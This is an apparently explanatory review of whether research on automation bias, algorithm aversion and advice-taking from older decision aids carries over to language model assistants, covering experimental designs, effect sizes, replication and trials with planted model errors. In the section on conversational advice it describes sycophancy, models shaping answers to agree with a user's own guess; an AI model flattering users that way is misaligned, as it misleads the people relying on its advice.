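# Do findings on earlier decision aids and chatbots carry over to language models?

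## What had been found before language models, and what does it mean for a finding to carry over?

Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study how people rely on automated advice: whether they follow it, check it or ignore it, and whether it improves their decisions. Until late 2022, most of this research dealt with decision aids and earlier chatbots. A decision aid gives a recommendation, score or alert on one defined kind of task, such as reading a scan or detecting an engine fire. Earlier chatbots were conversational programs that predated large language models and ran mainly on scripts, rules or retrieved replies.

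Hundreds of millions of people now take advice from language model assistants, which are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what employers, designers and regulators believe about how people treat these assistants comes from experiments with earlier decision aids and chatbots. Some of those beliefs may not hold for assistants, and to work out which ones, we need to know what the experiments measured.

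### The standard advice experiment

Psychologists built the field's main experiment, the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. A "judge" has to decide something, and an "advisor" offers an opinion that the judge is free to ignore. Researchers later put a machine in the advisor's place. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, follows the usual steps. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation and predicted again.

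The two-step design depends on the first answer, which records what the person thought before seeing the advice and so lets the experimenter attribute a change to the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the use of AI advice and found this design in 20 of them. But outside the laboratory few people write down their own answer before they look at the machine's, and researchers have tried making them do so as one remedy for blind acceptance. People may therefore be more careful in the standard experiment than they usually are. They also tend to have little at stake, since 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

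Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates under-reliance with a doctor who dismisses a correct AI diagnosis. Both terms describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust because trust guides the intention to rely, but people also follow a machine to save time or effort. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

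Studies do not all count over-reliance the same way. Suppose a doctor calls a malignant tumour benign, the AI does the same, and the doctor keeps that answer. The simplest count treats this as over-reliance because the doctor ended up agreeing with wrong advice, even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter count, dating from 2023, that leaves out every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. It measures how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies used the simple count and ten the strict one, so two papers can report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

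For numerical judgments there is a finer measure. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120. The weight on the advice is (120 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight can also fall outside that range. A final answer of 90 gives −0.25, because the person moved away from the advice, and 150 gives 1.25. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first guess of 100 and advice of 101, a small drift to 103 gives a weight of 3. Researchers typically reset negative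 weights to zero, which raises averages slightly.

According to the same work, a person who weights their own estimate and the advice by how precise each seems will give the advice a weight of r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the perceived precision of the advice relative to that of their own estimate. The weight is 0.5 when the two seem equally precise and 0.8 when the advice seems four times as precise. In practice, people usually give advice a weight below 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants, whose advisors were sometimes algorithms, and the average weight was 0.39.

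The weight of advice doesn't measure how good the advice was, so a weight of 0.9 that is sensible with an excellent advisor would be over-reliance with a bad one.

### Four bodies of earlier work

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Research on it grew rapidly in the 1990s with experiments in simulated cockpits and later moved into clinics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the bias in this older work, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. By about 2010, the accepted view was that both experts and novices show the bias.

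A second literature reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues named in 2015, means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, even when the algorithm's advice is at least as good. Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. By the time ChatGPT appeared, most researchers accepted that both occur and were looking for the conditions that produce each.

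Work on social responses to computers dates from the early 1990s. Its best-known starting point is a 1994 study of politeness toward computers. Researchers claimed that people automatically apply social rules such as politeness to machines in response to very slight cues, while denying that they do so.

People have also confided in chatbots since ELIZA, a simple script that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Around 2020, researchers who followed users over repeated conversations suspected that much of the attraction was a novelty effect, a response that is strong because a technology is new to the user and fades with exposure. If so, few friendships with a chatbot would outlast the first few weeks.

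### Four senses of "carry over"

Methodologists call the general problem external validity. EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, defines it in its guide *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* to cover variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Replacing a decision aid with an assistant changes the treatment, and often the task and the outcome too. For example, a ChatGPT user can get three paragraphs and argue with them, which a pilot can't do with a warning light.

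A finding carries over if it holds in the new setting, but a finding has several parts, and some may hold while others don't. One part is whether the effect still exists and runs in the same direction, for example whether people with an assistant still accept wrong answers that they would have avoided alone. Another is the size of the effect. If wrong advice used to spoil one decision in ten and now spoils one in three, the old finding is still right about the direction but badly understates the risk.

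The effect also depends on moderators, which are conditions that make it larger, smaller or reversed. In the 2022 meta-analysis, people who knew nothing about their advisor moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. People also gave more weight to advisors whom the experimenters had presented as good. How the advisor is presented could easily matter less with an assistant, because participants may arrive with months of experience of ChatGPT and a settled opinion of it, which a label on the screen may not shift much.

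Remedies matter most to anyone running a hospital or a school, but they can fail with language models even where the effect they target persists, because the mechanism they rely on may be missing. For example, showing a system's confidence next to its answer can help only if that confidence is reliable, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable confidence is harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

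For many combinations of finding and question, nobody has yet run the study. The verdict in these cases is "not yet tested" rather than "overturned", because we don't know whether the old result still holds.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Comparing the sizes of effects across experiments requires a common scale, since participants may estimate the number of coins in a jar in one experiment and the price of a house in another. The usual choice is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If people give an average weight of 0.45 to advice with a human's name on it and 0.35 to identical advice with an algorithm's, and the standard deviation is 0.25, then d is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Even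 with a medium effect, the two groups overlap a lot. At a d of 0.5, about 69% of the higher group exceed the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The interval around the pooled weight of advice is narrow, from 0.37 to 0.42, because so many people took part. A small experiment might give a d of 0.1 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. Those data fit a medium effect about as well as a small one in the opposite direction, so reporting "no effect" would be a mistake.

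This makes it much harder to tell whether an effect carries over at the same size than whether it carries over at all. The average study in the review by Raees and Papangelis had about 309 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can estimate d to within roughly 0.2 either way. If one such study tested a decision aid and another tested an assistant, the difference between their results would be uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so a drop in the effect from 0.5 to 0.3 would usually go unnoticed.

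Published estimates from the earlier period also tend to be too large. Zwaan, Etz and colleagues (2017), in *Making Replication Mainstream*, explain that journals favour statistically significant results, so studies that happened to find little go unpublished. A careful repeat will then tend to find a smaller effect even if the true effect hasn't changed. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 psychology studies, only 36% gave a significant effect in the original direction (Science in the Classroom, *Good science is reproducible science*). The weight-of-advice literature shows statistical signs of the same problem. So if an old effect is smaller when tested with an assistant, the assistant may not be the cause.

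### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication recreates the parts of an earlier study that researchers believe are necessary for its result, which here means using the same procedure with the same kind of machine. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by a deliberately different method, for example by replacing the decision aid with an assistant. According to Zwaan and colleagues, whether a replication is direct or conceptual depends on theory. If nobody had a reason to think that the kind of machine matters, a study that changed it would still count as direct, just as it would if it used students in Florida instead of Michigan. But there are many reasons to expect an assistant to make a difference, so most retests with language models are conceptual.

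A successful conceptual replication is valuable. *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress* (Crandall and Sherman, 2016) illustrates this with the speed of light. Ole Rømer inferred from eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel, but he repeated his observations for years without convincing the leading astronomers. James Bradley convinced them in 1729 by getting a similar figure from the apparent movement of stars. Repeating one method can also preserve its defects. In the 1960s, social psychologists kept finding that groups take more risks than individuals, but they kept using a set of stories that happened to favour risk. Studies with other materials later showed that groups can also shift toward caution. Research on decision aids also tends to reuse the same methods, including the two-step design and samples of crowd workers.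 Finding the same result with a conversation instead of an alert therefore tests it in a way that another study of alerts could not.

A finding's failure to carry over is much harder to interpret than its success. Suppose earlier experiments found that people followed a decision aid's wrong alerts, and a new one finds that people correct an assistant's wrong answers. The old result may have been a fluke, or it may be true of decision aids but not of assistants. The new experiment may also have been a poor test, with too few participants or with errors so obvious that anybody would have caught them. Crandall and Sherman trace this difficulty to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed in 1906 that every experiment tests an idea and a method together, so a failed prediction may be the fault of either.

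Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, describe how a hidden condition caused attempts at replication to fail. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves signal by means of a chemical, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed. Loewi had first used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond far less to the chemical. Nosek and Errington propose that researchers ask, before they see the data, whether a negative result would lower their confidence in the original claim. If it would not, the study tests how far the claim extends, and they would not call it a replication. Most experiments that replace a decision aid with an assistant are tests of this kind, so a negative result from one of them is weak evidence about what happens in cockpits.

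If a finding fails a retest on a new machine, the change of machine may be the reason, but Zwaan and colleagues accept explanations of this kind only as new hypotheses that need their own evidence. Otherwise, they argue, people could always defend a theory by pointing to changed circumstances, and it could never be shown to be wrong. For an assistant, that means naming the property that supposedly made the difference and running an experiment that varies it. Ideally, the experiment also includes the old decision aid, to check that the original effect still appears there.

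## What is different about a language model, and why might that change the results?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance on language models differs from over-reliance on decision aids for three reasons: people use the models interactively, the output is complex text that may be only partly right, and one system can be used for almost any purpose. They concede that evidence of harm is still limited, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable measures. These three properties need to be split up, because some aspects of them should strengthen the earlier findings and others should weaken them.

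### Does fluent prose raise trust?

Writing well used to take skill and effort, so readers could reasonably treat good prose as a sign of a competent author. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a "fluency trap", in which readers still trust good prose as if it took that effort, though language models can now produce it with almost none. If that is right, automation bias should be stronger with assistants than with alerts, and algorithm aversion weaker. In the experiment behind the claim, 81 people rated fluent false text 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. They couldn't tell the two apart, but this comparison alone doesn't show that fluency was the reason. Testing that would require a clumsily written version of the same falsehoods.

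McGrath and colleagues (2024, *Frontiers in Computer Science*) tested directly whether people place extra trust in ChatGPT's answers. They gave 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, each with a recommended answer from an "AI-assistant". One group saw answers from ChatGPT, and the other saw Google's featured snippets, which are passages the search engine takes from websites. When the answer was meant to be wrong, both versions contained the same false detail. Participants won five cents for a correct response, lost five for an incorrect one, and could decline to answer. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the share who followed the advice on any of the three questions.

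This is good evidence that language model text doesn't make people much more likely to follow advice than snippets do, but it doesn't show whether fluency matters, because the snippets were also fluent prose that people wrote for publication. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in how often people followed the advice. The participants didn't type a question or know that the text came from ChatGPT.

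A cleaner method is to keep the words identical and change only how they are presented. Anderl, Klein and colleagues did this with 1,222 people in two experiments, whose analysis plans they published in advance (*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, 2024). The experiments presented the same passages, some accurate and some containing errors, as a chatbot's typed reply, a voice assistant's spoken answer or an encyclopedia page. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia page. For the typing chatbot, this disadvantage was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

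Fluency can't explain the chatbot's disadvantage, since the wording was the same and people found the chatbot and the page about equally easy to read. But people had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they used the chatbot, averaging about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the page. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a related result with 405 people in Poland. False health claims seemed more credible in a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than in an online article. Since people write forum posts, the format may matter more than whether a machine wrote the text. The experiment used only two false claims, one of which recommended urine therapy, so the result might not hold for others.

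Ratings of credibility may also overstate how much a text affects decisions. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found scientific text more credible after it had been passed repeatedly from one AI to another, but they were no more inclined to use the artificial sweeteners it discussed.

### Length and expressed confidence

Length and certainty of tone are easier to vary than fluency, and their effects are clearer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one part of the study, 179 participants saw explanations at three lengths, each opening with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The stated certainty strongly affected how much participants believed the answer. They also believed long explanations more than short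 ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its certainty.

The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, which are not meaningfully different. Even with the models' ordinary explanations, it was only about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey to readers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

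In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated tone more strictly. They planted errors in some step-by-step explanations of moral judgments and changed only the words that signal certainty, such as "perhaps" or "clearly". Each of 800 participants saw one explanation. With hedged wording, 50% flagged an error, compared with 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. These averages seem to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Agreement with the verdict and stated trust hardly changed, so a study that measured only those would have missed the effect.

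In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants judged 15 pieces of reasoning from GPT-5, each between 42 and 150 words long. They caught wrong conclusions 54% of the time when the reasoning was of medium length, compared with 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. This suggests that shorter answers aren't always better, but I would not put much weight on the peak in the middle.

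Only seven of the 15 pieces were wrong, two or three for each length, so one unusually obvious error could produce the whole pattern.

### Reasons with every answer

Explanations were optional in earlier decision aids, and designers who added them often hoped they would help people notice bad advice. Language model assistants give reasons by default. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, and they may not describe how the model reached it.

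Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. Their 308 participants each answered eight of 12 hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. An answer from Theta without an explanation is close to what earlier decision aids offered. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with incorrect ones from 78% to 83%. Without explanations, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The results match the direction of the earlier finding that explanations increase acceptance of both good and bad advice.

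An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the self-contradictory explanations less often than the consistent ones. As models improve, such contradictions should become rarer and so would protect people less often.

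A more recent result suggests the opposite. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received one of two kinds of explanation or none. Their confidence in their decisions and their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI were practically the same in all three groups. Park and colleagues found that self-ratings can stay the same while scrutiny changes, so this result is weaker evidence than a count of decisions would be.

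### One system for every task

Someone who uses the same scan reader every day can learn roughly how often it is wrong, but a language model's error rate varies by topic. Suppose an assistant errs on 1% of questions about capital cities and 30% of questions about local tax rules. A user who has mostly asked about capitals will trust its answer to a tax question far too much. Ibrahim and colleagues call this an illusion of universal competence, and cite research in which people misjudged how a model's successes and failures in one area extend to another.

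Automation bias could therefore be worse on the tasks where the assistant is weakest. Algorithm aversion could change in either direction. Some of the older evidence for it came from people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake. A user who sees an assistant make a simple arithmetic mistake might stop trusting its legal summaries, even if they are very good, or might decide that it is only bad at arithmetic and keep using it for other tasks. McGrath and colleagues found that telling people about an error lowered their trust by a similar amount for ChatGPT's text and Google's snippets, with average ratings of 4.20 out of 7 after a wrong second answer and 4.66 after a right one. All three of their questions were trivia, so they did not test whether the loss of trust spreads from one kind of task to another.

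### Advice that the user can argue with

An assistant's advice depends partly on the user's questions, whereas in the standard advice experiment the researcher fixes what the advisor says. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work with ChatGPT over several turns, and some became suspicious when its answers changed. Conversation can reduce over-reliance by giving people more chances to catch a mistake, but only if they use those chances. In the experiment with Theta, the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer fell from 71% to 28% when the answer came with an explanation, and the fall was nearly as steep for incorrect answers.

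Conversation also makes reliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept an assistant's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing of a problem without following any particular suggestion. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, can also distort the measures. Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins. An independent advisor says 140, and the person moves 40% of the way there, to 116, which is a weight of advice of 0.4. A sycophantic assistant that has heard the guess says 110, and the person accepts this completely. The weight of advice is now 1, its usual maximum, although the person has moved only 10 coins instead of 16. By this measure reliance has risen sharply, but the main problem is that the assistant's advice was only a slightly altered version of the person's own guess.

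In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied live conversations while holding the arguments constant. Their 407 participants read experts' advice on a flood barrier for a fictional city, voted on the budget the experts recommended, and then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Most of those who had approved the budget then rejected it. But the assistant's arguments always came last, and no group read them as plain text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from talking to a machine and how much from hearing the other side.

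### Memory, warmth and familiarity

Most experiments on social responses to computers involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, stress that an assistant with memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation a person is using an assistant that their earlier conversations helped to shape. This adaptation could strengthen social responses. It could also make a novelty effect fade more slowly, because the assistant keeps changing as the user gets used to it.

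Yazan and colleagues found that warmth did not simply make people more compliant. They had some assistants use greetings, praise and emojis, and some explain matters in terms of the participant's job or hobby. Each change on its own made the assistant less persuasive than the plain version, while an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither change detectably affected the final decisions. However, one short conversation about an imaginary city is weak evidence about the effects of spending months with an assistant that remembers the user's life.

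Users have changed too. Participants in the 1990s were often using a kind of machine for the first time, whereas OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Familiarity should weaken any result that depended on novelty, and perhaps also the effect of labels. Anderl and colleagues found that it made no difference whether their materials carried the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or no brand. But familiarity doesn't necessarily make people careful. In the flood barrier experiment, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more.

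### Choosing when to ask

Experimenters normally show every participant advice on every question. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to consult an assistant, and those who dislike machine advice can avoid it. A study of regular users may therefore find little algorithm aversion even if aversion is as common as ever in the population.

People also choose which questions to ask an assistant. They have little reason to ask about things they already know, so these questions probably include more that they can't easily check. They also choose whether to check the answers, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less. The average harm from wrong advice could therefore be larger with an assistant than with a decision aid, even if both affected people in the same way on each kind of question.

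### Transporting an effect

Statisticians call the general procedure transporting an effect. It requires the effect under each relevant condition, and the share of cases that fall under each condition in the new setting:

average effect in the new setting = sum over conditions of (share of cases there × effect under that condition)

In an invented example, wrong advice lowers people's accuracy by 5 percentage points where checking is easy and by 25 where it is hard. In the old experiment, 60% of the cases were easy to check, so the average drop was 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 points. Only 20% of the questions people bring to an assistant are easy to check, so the average drop there is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 points. That is more than 50% larger than in the experiment, even though people are no more easily misled on either kind of question.

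The shares and the effects usually come from different sources. Records of real conversations can help establish the shares, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they mostly don't show users' private beliefs or later decisions. Controlled experiments can measure the effects, but typically for only one or two features at a time, while a real conversation combines many.

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), participants searched several thousand New York events for one they would like to attend, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Participants who had only a chat interface valued the events they ended up with less than participants with ordinary filters valued theirs. The loss occurred among people who were browsing, while those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with chat. A ticket site whose visitors mostly know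 what they want should therefore expect a smaller average loss from replacing filters with chat than one whose visitors mostly browse. The results didn't differ significantly between GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gives some reason to apply them to other models.

Reweighting works only if the list of conditions includes everything that both alters the effect and differs between the settings. Each condition must also have occurred in the old experiment. Pilots could not ask a warning light to justify its warning, so experiments on warning lights provide no estimate to reweight for people who ask a language model to justify its answer.

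The prediction also fails when the model changes the effect within a condition, and several of the differences above could do this. In the invented example, confident prose might discourage people from checking even the easy cases and raise the loss there from 5 points to 12. With 20% easy cases, the average loss would then be 22.4 points instead of the predicted 21. Links to sources might instead make the hard cases easier to check and reduce the loss there from 25 points to 15. The average would then be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 points, the same as the old figure. An experimenter who compared only the averages would report that the finding had carried over at full size, even though more of the cases were hard and the effect in those cases had shrunk by two fifths.

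## Do people still follow wrong advice?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from flight simulators. In Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), crews handled a simulated engine shutdown with either a paper checklist or an electronic one. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx's *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), the electronic checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it complied even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Only 25% of those using the paper checklist made the same mistake. Mosier and colleagues concluded that electronic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because crews read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems.

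Pilots can follow wrong advice even when they know better. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display gave a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, but almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. They then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have justified doing so.

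### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias has two forms, errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem that the system did not flag). Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured both with 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of whom had an automated aid. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very reliable but could fail. According to Aviation Today, students with the aid followed about 65% of its false prompts and missed 41% of the problems that the gauges showed but the aid did not flag, while students without an aid missed 3% of those same problems.

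The omission result is the stronger of the two because it can be compared directly with how students did without an aid. Those students never received a false prompt, so nobody knows how often they would have taken the same wrong action unprompted. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on identical events with and without the aid, and reports that people with the aid did modestly better whenever it worked properly.

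The same remedy can also affect the two kinds of error differently. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias, the training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Having people work in pairs reduced neither. Findings about one kind of error therefore don't reliably apply to the other.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often people overlook a danger that software fails to flag and how often they follow a false alarm. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients, each with one clearly dangerous medicine on the list. The software gave correct alerts for three patients and, as a control, no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The instructions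 told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug reference.

Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with faulty software. False alarms raised the share of cases in which students withheld a safe medicine from 7% to 64%.

### The reviews of clinical software

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers on automation bias, with a focus on health care. According to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (*Automation bias*, 2026), their pooled estimate was that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so 40 wrong decisions in 100 would become about 50. They listed trust, inexperience with the task, workload and time pressure among the influences on the bias.

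Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias even in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which the machine's output was hard to verify, although most human factors researchers at the time believed that the bias arises only when people do several things at once. They also found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. The older literature therefore shows much more clearly that the bias exists than how large it is.

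A more recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covered 35 studies published up to April 2025. It is less useful for understanding language models than its date suggests, because it excluded preprints and conference papers, which is how the two most informative language model studies described below first appeared.

### Doctors with ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could choose to read recommendations from GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT.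 The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half of the doctors and, for the other half, planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

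These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed group's scores on the other three cases were lower by about 28 points overall and about 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. The averages also understate the effect because they include doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

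The trial is good evidence that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, even among trained doctors who are free to ignore it. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

The trial also can't establish whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, because both groups received AI advice, according to its public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). If the doctors would have scored 75% without AI, the sound advice raised their scores by about 10 points and the flawed advice lowered them by less than 2. If they would have scored 84%, the sound advice barely helped and the flawed advice lowered their scores by almost 11 points. The results are consistent with both possibilities, which have very different implications for a hospital. Other trials have compared doctors with and without access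 to a model, but they mostly measure whether access helps on average.

The same team later tested a remedy in a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Both groups received advice with planted errors, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice did less harm with the newer model.

### Planted and natural errors

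Planting an error lets researchers compare doctors' performance on the same case with and without the error, so they can attribute any difference to it. If they waited for a model to make its own errors, those might occur mainly on difficult cases, which doctors would also get wrong without the model's advice.

Both the number and the kind of errors are artificial. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were wrong. If each wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and a model errs in 5% of cases, the average loss is only 1.4 points. But this assumes that doctors respond to a wrong recommendation the same way however often they see one. A doctor who hasn't seen an error for a month may not check for one, whereas catching two in an hour may make a doctor suspicious of the third. The loss per error could then be larger in practice than in the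 trial, even though the average loss is smaller.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. When a researcher inserts a wrong diagnosis, some of the surrounding reasoning may still point to the right one. A model that makes its own mistake may give reasons that support the mistake, although some of the natural explanations described in the previous section contradicted themselves.

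### Search with a language model

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested people on errors that a language model made itself, and included a group without a language model. In the first experiment, 90 American crowd workers chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space relative to its length. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered questions in prose but could not hold a conversation. The first four pairs were easy for the model. Everyone's fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to confuse its seats-up and seats-down cargo space.

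People took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision with the language model and 3.4 with the search engine. They asked the model fewer but more complicated questions. On the four easy pairs, 95% of decisions were right with the model and 92% with search, which is not a significant difference. On the fifth pair, accuracy was 47% with the model and 93% with search, so the pair was not hard for people who looked up the figures themselves.

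Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer about the fifth pair of cars, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received accurate answers and all chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about either car. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so the people who had received false information seem not to have noticed.

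Unlike a pilot with a faulty checklist, these users influenced whether they got bad advice. Among those who asked only one question, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's wording, while most who got a right answer had used their own words. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers. The people who got wrong answers were therefore not a random sample, and may have been less careful to begin with. The comparison between the model and the search engine doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the tools at random.

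Accuracy fell to 47% on only one question, which the researchers chose because the model failed on it. Over all five pairs, accuracy averaged about 86% with the model and 92% with search. The model's 3-point advantage on easy pairs could easily be due to chance, so the time saved is the more certain benefit. If the advantage were real, it would outweigh the 46-point loss as long as fewer than about 6% of decisions were difficult ones.

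The second experiment gave 120 people the same kind of task with an older model, GPT-3, because it provided the probability it had assigned to each number in its answers. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable ones highlighted in green. The researchers supplied the model with correct measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair, so it was likely to make a mistake there, which a follow-up question would usually correct.

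Accuracy on that last pair was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. The three groups did about equally well on the easy pairs. Highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both of the last two tasks by asking for the whole comparison at once. All 19 got a right answer on the first of these tasks and a wrong one on the second, but only two followed up meaningfully on either. With highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong.

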